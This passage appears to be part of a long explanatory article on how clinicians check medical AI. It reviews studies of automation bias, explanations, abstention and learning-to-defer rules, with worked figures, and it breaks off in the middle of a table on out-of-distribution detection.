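Most clinical AI systems depend on a doctor to catch their mistakes. The software marks a mammogram or suggests a diagnosis, and the doctor examines the same case and can overrule it. The doctor can check an actual answer, unlike someone who has to decide in advance whether to use the AI, but seeing that answer can also change the doctor's own judgement.

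### Solving a case and noticing a failure

To correct the AI, a doctor must be able to solve the case and also notice that the AI got it wrong. People can have one ability without the other. A radiologist may be able to find a small tumour alone but overlook it when the software marks nothing. A patient may suspect that a chatbot's answer is unreliable without knowing a better one.

To separate the two abilities, researchers have to compare how people do with and without the AI's answer on cases the AI gets wrong. A study that only counts how often people agree with a wrong answer overstates the AI's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake alone.

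One reason people miss errors is *anchoring*, in which the first number or diagnosis they see pulls their own estimate towards it. Anchoring happens whether that first answer comes from a colleague or a computer, whereas automation bias is specific to machines. A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first is open to both, and researchers can rarely separate the two in experiments. People also become less vigilant when errors are rare.

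### How few errors a reader meets

Suppose an AI is right on 98% of scans and a radiologist checks 50 of its answers a day. On average, the radiologist meets one error a day among 49 right answers. Suppose also that the radiologist corrects 70% of the errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the right answers. The results for 1,000 scans would be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepts | 931 | 6 |
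| Radiologist overrules | 49 | 14 |

The final answer is right on 945 of the 1,000 scans, fewer than the 980 that the AI gets right alone. Only 14 of the 63 overrulings (22%) are justified, so a radiologist who gets feedback will learn that disagreeing with the AI is usually a mistake. Always accepting the AI's answer would raise accuracy to 98%, but all 20 of its errors would then reach patients. The radiologist's check is still worthwhile if an uncorrected AI error does more than 3.5 times as much harm as overruling a correct answer.

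Some kinds of error can be much rarer. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard professor Jeremy Wolfe puts the prevalence of disease in North American breast screening at about 0.4%, and notes that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer. If an AI finds 90% of those cancers, it will miss about one in every 2,500 mammograms. A reader who checks 50 mammograms a day would see one of these misses about every ten weeks.

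Wolfe's point is about rare diseases. It plausibly applies to rare AI errors too, but this is hard to test because researchers make errors common in order to collect enough of them. In the main experiments on doctors, the AI is wrong in about 30% to 50% of the cases where it gives advice. These experiments can show that wrong advice misleads people, but not how closely a radiologist checks the software after a month without a visible mistake.

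### Mammogram readers shown wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

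| Readers' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the study used no real AI, so it measured how radiologists responded to suggestions they believed came from one. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

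In a British study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked.

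Without the AI, the typical reader found 71% of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, or ten. With the AI's output on the screen, the typical reader found 39%, or between five and six. When the software marked nothing or marked the wrong place, many readers missed cancers they could find on their own.

Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated on fewer points per second in these cases with the AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47). This drop of about 6% is too small to explain on its own why they found little more than half as many cancers with the AI. They may have looked at the tumours and judged them less suspicious.

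The readers may also have become generally less willing to recall women for further tests. On the healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, although automation bias should have lowered it. A general shift towards fewer recalls would explain both this rise and the missed cancers. All the readers did the unaided round first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of reading the same cases twice. A second reading alone seems unlikely to make a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14.

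AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers advise manufacturers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. When the AI misses a cancer, it gives the reader no marked region to inspect, as it would with a false alarm.

### Whether explanations help

A doctor might recognise bad reasoning if the software showed how it reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

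Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonable model, and the other three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions that had influenced the prediction.

| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in points |
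|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 |
| Reasonable model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant, though the confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2 leaves a modest benefit possible. The test conditions favoured explanations, because the biased models' heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to work out that the highlighted area was bone, that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and that the prediction was therefore worthless.

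A small study in Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, found a much larger benefit from heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered ratings 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

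Part of this improvement may come from the design. The heatmap round always came last, so the radiologists were seeing each mammogram for the third time. The researchers also altered the ratings by hand, but the heatmaps probably still reflected the model's original reading. A mismatch between the two would have given the radiologists a clue that they would not get from a genuine error. Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced a model but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

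Language models can explain their answers in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The last column covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

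| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. The last column doesn't support this, since radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all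 three. There were also only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format.

A ranked list of five looks complete, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it may discourage doctors from considering anything not on it.

Explanations are most dangerous for people who cannot check them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. No other kind of explanation changed accuracy as much in either direction. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, and medical students' results were between those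 of the other two groups.

### Physicians given wrong advice by language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether errors in AI advice mislead doctors trained to use AI. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

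Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases where the advice had no errors, so if the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about twice as large.

The trial had no group without AI, so its results combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and do not show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. It also did not compare trained with untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat.

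Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a good way to measure how many mistakes an AI adds to those people would make anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them. In the others, the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

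When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. On these estimates, about 70% of the apparent deference to the AI would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to settle whether seeing the suggestion influenced the doctors.

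The assistant still helped overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The doctors without it could not look anything up, which favours the AI, and at least one of the three researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant.

### What people make of expressed uncertainty

Doctors and patients could decide more easily when to trust an answer if they knew how confident the model was. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own. They recruited 301 people online and showed each person 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's token probabilities.

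| Model and questions | AUROC, model's own confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did little better than guessing. These people were also too confident in the answers to the multiple-choice questions. The size of their overconfidence depends on the questions, and the researchers chose to include many on which the models were unsure. The two models tested on multiple-choice questions were right only 50% to 55% of the time.

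In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, though the extra length did not help them recognise errors. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was.

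Steyvers and colleagues then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. People's estimates in these trials were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that developers could easily improve people's judgments by matching the wording to the model's confidence, provided they can obtain a good confidence score. Doing so would not help with confident errors, since those answers would still be worded as "sure".

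Knowing better when to trust the model did not lead participants to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned to notice when the model was likely to be wrong, but often couldn't find the right answer themselves. A specialist could make better use of the warning, while a lay person would need someone to ask.

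People who doubt an AI's answer may still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### Errors that experts catch

Some specialists resist bad advice well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases. Each group had only 30 readings.

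Doctors can also be too reluctant to follow advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested 223 dermatologists, who classified images first on their own and then with AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 7%, far less than in the mammogram studies, but correct advice raised it by only 3%.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows that doctors can be selective about accepting an AI's diagnosis and still be wrong most of the times they overrule it. Clinicians made an initial diagnosis from an image, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33.

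These figures imply that when the AI's recommendation differed from their own diagnosis, the clinicians rejected at least two thirds of the wrong recommendations and at most 16% of the right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But the AI was right in most of these disagreements, so the clinicians still rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones, as in the arithmetic above. Across all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's recommendation and abandoned 46 right diagnoses.

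### Recording one's own judgement first

The ear-disease clinicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and Pesapane recommends this order as the easiest protection against anchoring. The evidence for it is mixed. Columbia DBMI reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. In the Milan experiment, however, the order made little difference: when radiologists saw the altered rating second, they changed a correct first impression to match it in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed it when they saw it first.

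Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the AI go first with having the physician go first, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher. The AI did well on these cases by itself, so deferring to it would usually have raised a physician's score. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

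It also revealed a problem with asking the physician first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had. The AI had received the physician's diagnoses along with the case and apparently anchored on them. To give an independent second opinion, the AI should produce its answer before it receives the physician's.

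Warning people how often the AI is wrong may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with advice from an AI that was wrong about one kind of image. On those images, people made errors 29% of the time if they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they had read that it was 80% correct, and 13% if they had read that it was 20% wrong. The warning did not make them reject correct advice. It is unclear whether the effect would last through months of clinical work, with far fewer errors.

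### Whether people and machines fail on the same cases

People often struggle with the same inputs as the AI, which limits how much a human check can add. In the image-labelling experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people were right on only a little over half of the images the AI got wrong, well below their average accuracy. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, before seeing any advice, participants answered wrongly in about 11% of the cases the AI got right and made the same mistake as the AI in about 26% of the cases it got wrong. Taib's readers, working alone, would have recalled 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked.

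Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for errors that comparing several models might not reveal. They trained five kinds of network on close-up photographs of skin lesions and selected images that all five had misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on those they all got wrong.

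For such images, a dermatologist looking at the same photograph is a poor safeguard, and the patient may need a better photograph or a biopsy. But the comparison leaves out images that only some of the networks got wrong, and dermatologists may do much better on those. It also tests whether dermatologists could diagnose the image, not whether they would have noticed a problem. They could choose "Other" when unsure, but the analysis excluded those responses. They did identify 18 of the 270 images as too blurred or too poor in quality to diagnose.

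Some errors that automatic judges miss should be obvious to a person, including those of the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. An 82-year-old with heart failure is a familiar kind of patient, so an OOD detector has no basis for flagging the case, but a clinician who reads the symptoms and laboratory results has the evidence to reject a diagnosis of pneumonia. The biased predictions nevertheless made the clinicians less accurate.

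The same problem could arise when a chest X-ray shows a fracture and the model has no label for fractures. Most radiologists would recognise the fracture if they looked for it, but they may not look when the screen shows "no disease". The mammography software similarly gave Taib's readers no warning of the cancers it had missed.

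## What happens to a case after the AI abstains

An abstention prevents an error only if whoever takes over the case gets it right. If the judge in the invented hospital withholds exactly the model's 86 wrong answers, but radiologists then misread 30 of those 86 scans, 30 patients still receive a wrong diagnosis. Coverage and selective risk don't count these errors, because they measure only the cases the model answers.

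Researchers who count such errors usually simulate the handover. They collect answers from the AI and from people working alone, then calculate how often the pair would have been right if the AI had kept some cases and passed on the rest. The 87% accuracy in the image-labelling experiment by Fügener and colleagues was calculated this way. The calculation assumes that a person who reads "the AI defers to you" decides exactly as they would without an AI.

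### A test on hospital clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in the group's earlier heatmap experiment. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were contributing, since a patient could have all three or none. They also chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for these conditions.

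Every clinician began with three patients and no AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, a message saying that the model was deferring to them replaced any prediction likely to mislead. Before starting, this group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The researchers, not the AI, decided when it would abstain. They used the known diagnoses to choose 28 of its 135 predictions to hide. Only about one in ten of the hidden predictions was right, compared with 91% of the 107 that stayed visible. No real confidence score selects this well, so the study tests how people react to an abstention, not how well a model can choose when to abstain.

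The table covers only the 28 selected predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Treatment decision right | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

Hiding the predictions almost restored diagnostic accuracy, the study's preregistered main outcome. It recovered less than half of the loss in treatment accuracy, although the remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Clinicians who received the message gave no more unneeded treatments than those without AI, but they missed as many needed ones as those who saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

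Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. They may also have concentrated on the conditions for which the AI still gave a prediction. The study can't separate these explanations, because no group had predictions hidden without a message. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not significant, which makes the finding about missed treatments less secure.

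Experience with similar tools may protect against the effect. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, and from 35% to 37% among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians.

Abstention still looks worthwhile when the cases with visible predictions are included. On those cases, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI and 83% for the group that had the misleading predictions hidden. Across both sets of cases, weighted by size, roughly 73% of treatment decisions were right without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the misleading ones hidden. A real system would hide more right predictions and show more wrong ones, so its gain would probably be smaller.

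### What to tell the person who takes over

In an earlier experiment, a message about the abstention made people more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether an animal was present in 80 images on which a model had abstained. The images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which often take photographs with no animal in them. The researchers chose images so that the model's prediction was right for half of them, and varied what they told participants about each one. Two of the figures below are approximate, calculated from the published averages.

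| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told of the abstention** | 58.4% right | about 56.5% right |
| **Told of the abstention** | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew the model had abstained expected a hard image and concentrated more. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions hurt more than right ones helped. When people weren't told that the model had abstained, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by 5.1. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so right predictions corrected fewer answers.

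Both experiments contradict the usual assumption, but in opposite directions. One difference is that the Serengeti task had a single yes-or-no question, so hiding the prediction left no predictions on the screen, while the clinicians often still saw predictions for the patient's other conditions. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other tasks or for experts.

Even with the best message, handing images over to people may have barely improved accuracy. In the full test set, the model's predictions were right for 58% of the images on which it abstained. The online participants were right on about 66% of the images the model got right and 50% of those it got wrong. If the model had been right on 58% of the images they saw, they would have been right on about 60%, hardly better than the model. Experienced volunteers might have done better.

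A system can also pass on its reasoning when it defers a case, which is called *guided deferral*. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built such a system around a small language model that reads written reports of spinal MRI scans and looks for three kinds of narrowing. For each possible finding, the model gives the probability that the narrowing is present, the best reason to think it is and the best reason to think it isn't. A separate classifier estimates the same probability from the model's internal activations, and the system defers the cases closest to 50%.

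In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 cases. Each participant answered first. If their answer differed from the model's, they saw the model's reasons and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they outperformed the model. Whether they changed their answers depended significantly on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

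This seems to contradict the advice from the Serengeti experiment to hide the prediction, but the tasks differ. Participants in the pilot had committed to an answer first and could check the model's reasons against a written report, which is easier than checking a claim about a faint shape in a photograph. The pilot also had no group that learned only that the model disagreed, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look. Participants got no help when they and the model made the same mistake, because the reasons appeared only after a disagreement.

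### Sending the case to whoever is more likely to be right

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral. *Learning to defer* replaces that price with the person's own chance of making a mistake. Let m(x) be the chance that the model is wrong about case x, h(x) the chance that the person is wrong, and c the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. The system should defer when

h(x) + c < m(x).

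The model should keep a hard case if the person would find it even harder. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer in 2017, and Mozannar and Sontag later found a sound way to train one model both to predict and to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) distinguishes these early methods, which train the predictor and the deferral rule together, from later ones that learn only when to overrule a finished model. A hospital that has bought its software needs one of the later methods, because they leave the model unchanged.

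The rule compares the model's error rate with that of the person on duty, so the best threshold depends on who that person is. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, and the hospital knows from past cases how often the model, a specialist and a trainee make mistakes at each level of the model's confidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model's confidence | Scans | Model's errors | Specialist's errors | Trainee's errors |
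|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 700 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 24 | 16 | 30 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 35 | 20 | 30 |

If time costs nothing, the hospital should defer the lower two groups to the specialist but only the lowest group to the trainee. The total errors, whoever makes them, are:

| Scans deferred | Specialist on duty | Trainee on duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| Confidence below 80% | 58 | 68 |
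| Confidence below 95% | 50 | 74 |
| All | 64 | 116 |

A 95% threshold is the best of the four choices during the day, when the specialist works. If the hospital keeps that threshold at night, when the trainee takes over, the system makes one more error than the model would alone, even though the trainee reads 300 scans.

The calculation needs h(x) for people who know that the AI has abstained, because Jabbour and colleagues found that this knowledge can change their errors. The calculation also needs past cases like the new one. If a scan shows a disease the model has never seen, but the model is 99% confident in its answer, the scan falls in the top group and stays with the model, even if the trainee would easily have recognised the disease.

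### The risk of the whole system

Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, plot totals like these as a *joint risk-coverage curve*. At each coverage τ, the curve shows

joint risk(τ) = model's errors / all cases + people's errors / all cases.

An ordinary risk-coverage curve leaves out the second term. If the model ranks its answers well, its selective risk keeps falling as it answers fewer cases, so judged by this curve alone, it should answer almost none. The joint curve also includes the risk on the cases the model doesn't answer. In the specialist example, the joint risk falls from 7.3% when the model answers everything to 5.0% at 70% coverage, then rises to 6.4% when the specialist reads every scan.

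The researchers drew such curves for ovarian tumours, using ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres. They had readings from 66 doctors, about 14 for each patient, and tried seven ways of obtaining a confidence score. Every combined system could outperform both the doctors alone and its model alone. For images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined system raised F1 by about four points while using a quarter of the doctors' time.

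When the patients came from new hospitals or the images from new machines, the model alone lost its advantage over the doctors, and the best systems referred more cases to them. A safeguard should do this, but Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar cases may not carry over, so a hospital would need to collect its own cases to set a new one.

Their gains are somewhat optimistic, because they report each system's results using whichever confidence score gave the lowest joint risk on the test cases. It is also uncertain what share of familiar cases a system should refer. The best share was 5% with one method and 40% with another, even though the methods' overall scores hardly differed, and the test set had only 278 patients. Plain softmax confidence again performed about as well as more elaborate scores.

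### Adding a deferral rule to a finished product

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system for AI products whose internals a hospital cannot change. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians were more often right at each level of the score, and it defers new cases to a clinician when their scores fall in the range where clinicians did better. A setting controls how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm.

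With few past cases, these estimates are noisy, and many thresholds look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths each estimate by including cases with similar scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets of past cases but helped with a small American set.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had breast cancer within 39 months. The share of cancers found looks low partly because the total includes cancers that appeared long after the scan. The full results give two settings of CoDoC for each set of readers, and the table shows one of them.

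| | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to that whole process | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row shows the strongest result. CoDoC matched the usual process at finding cancers, gave fewer false alarms and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The headline claim is a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the figures in the table imply about 20%.

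In the result for a single reader, CoDoC detected more cancers than the AI alone, but its specificity was 2.1 points lower. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this as an improvement without a loss of specificity, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. In this group of women, CoDoC would have found about 32 more cancers than the AI alone and recalled about 530 more women without cancer. Many screening programmes might accept 17 extra recalls for each additional cancer, but they should make that choice knowingly.

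CoDoC, paired with a different company's AI, also outperformed a single reader at an American centre. It cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with the reader's 84.5%, and found the same share of cancers. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the test could easily have missed a drop in detection.

On chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, the deferral rule CoDoC helped three of five commercial AI products. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferring gained nothing. To check that CoDoC wasn't at fault, the researchers let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of confidence and tuned it on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the AI. No rule based on those two products' confidence scores could have done much better, so a clinic using either one would have used its radiologists'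 time on referrals without improving the results.

The researchers calculated all these results from old records, in which the clinicians had made their decisions without knowing that an AI had abstained, so Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The records also contained the usual mix of easy and hard cases, while a clinician receiving cases from CoDoC would mostly see ones where the AI's prediction was uncertain.

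### When the queue is full

Deferral also delays other patients. Suppose a hospital sends 80 scans an hour through a model, and a radiologist can read ten an hour. If the model defers 10% of them, eight an hour reach the radiologist. Under the simplest assumptions of queueing theory, with random arrivals and variable reading times, the average time until a deferred scan has been read is

1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 hours.

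If the model defers 12%, the time rises to 1 / (10 − 9.6) = 2.5 hours. A patient with an untreated pneumothorax then waits five times as long as at 10%, although the change would look trivial on a risk-coverage curve.

A change of equipment could give the model good reason to abstain on more scans than the radiologist can read. If the model rejected half of the scans, roughly as happened with slides from other centres in the lymphoma study by Syrykh and colleagues, it would send 40 an hour to a radiologist who can read ten, and the backlog would grow by 30 scans an hour.

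*To Defer or Not to Defer?* therefore makes the penalty for deferring depend on the state of the queue. In the example with the specialist, deferring the 100 least certain scans prevents 15 errors, or about one for every seven readings. Deferring the next 200 prevents eight, or one for every 25, so on a busy day the hospital should stop deferring those 200 first. This works for an ordinary rush, but if a new scanner has caused the backlog, deferring fewer scans would make the model answer ones it cannot be relied on to read. Switching the AI off for that scanner would be safer, but the hospital would need enough staff to read its scans.

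Most research on deferral leaves out limits on how many cases a person can review. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most studies consider one model and one person and fix the rule in advance from past records, and it adds long-run limits on each reviewer's workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with the number of cases they have already handled. If a specialist's accuracy falls during a shift, the AI may need to use the same deferral threshold for that specialist in the evening as it uses for a trainee.

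Choosing more carefully which cases to defer can also shorten the queue. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of the model's uncertainty to a standard deferral method. To reach the same F1 of 0.96 at finding fluid around the lungs, the modified method deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, though 36% is still a heavy load for a busy department.

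Sometimes so few cases are referred that reviewers' capacity doesn't matter. Bondi and colleagues limited deferral to about 1% of their Serengeti photographs. They estimated that this would cut the monthly work from 109,000 images and 302 hours to about 1,000 images and three hours.

### Using the answers to improve the detector

A doctor's diagnosis of a deferred case can also help the system with later ones. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds a small number of these diagnoses back to an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector as cases arrive. The system compares each diagnosis with the list of diseases the model can classify to determine whether the image is OOD, so the doctor doesn't have to make that judgement.

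CHILD first splits the detector's past scores into a familiar-looking and an unfamiliar-looking group, at the point that best separates them. It then sends images that fall just on the familiar side for review, because accepting an unfamiliar image is more dangerous than rejecting a familiar one. It can send at most 5% of images. It stores the features of each reviewed image in either a confirmed familiar or a confirmed unfamiliar collection, and never retrains the model.

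For each new image, CHILD finds the most similar image in each collection and adjusts the detector's score:

new score = old score + 0.08 × (similarity to familiar − similarity to unfamiliar + H).

A higher score means the image is more familiar. H is 0 unless either similarity reaches 0.8, in which case it is 1 if the closer match is familiar and −1 if it is unfamiliar. Suppose a new image has a similarity of 0.6 to the nearest familiar image and 0.9 to the nearest unfamiliar one. The adjustment is 0.08 × (0.6 − 0.9 − 1) = −0.104, which makes the detector more likely to flag the new image.

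Across four medical image collections, feedback on 5% of images raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819. The false-pass rate fell from 73% to 60%, but nearly all of this improvement came from two collections:

| Images | False-pass rate, no feedback | False-pass rate, CHILD |
|---|---|---|
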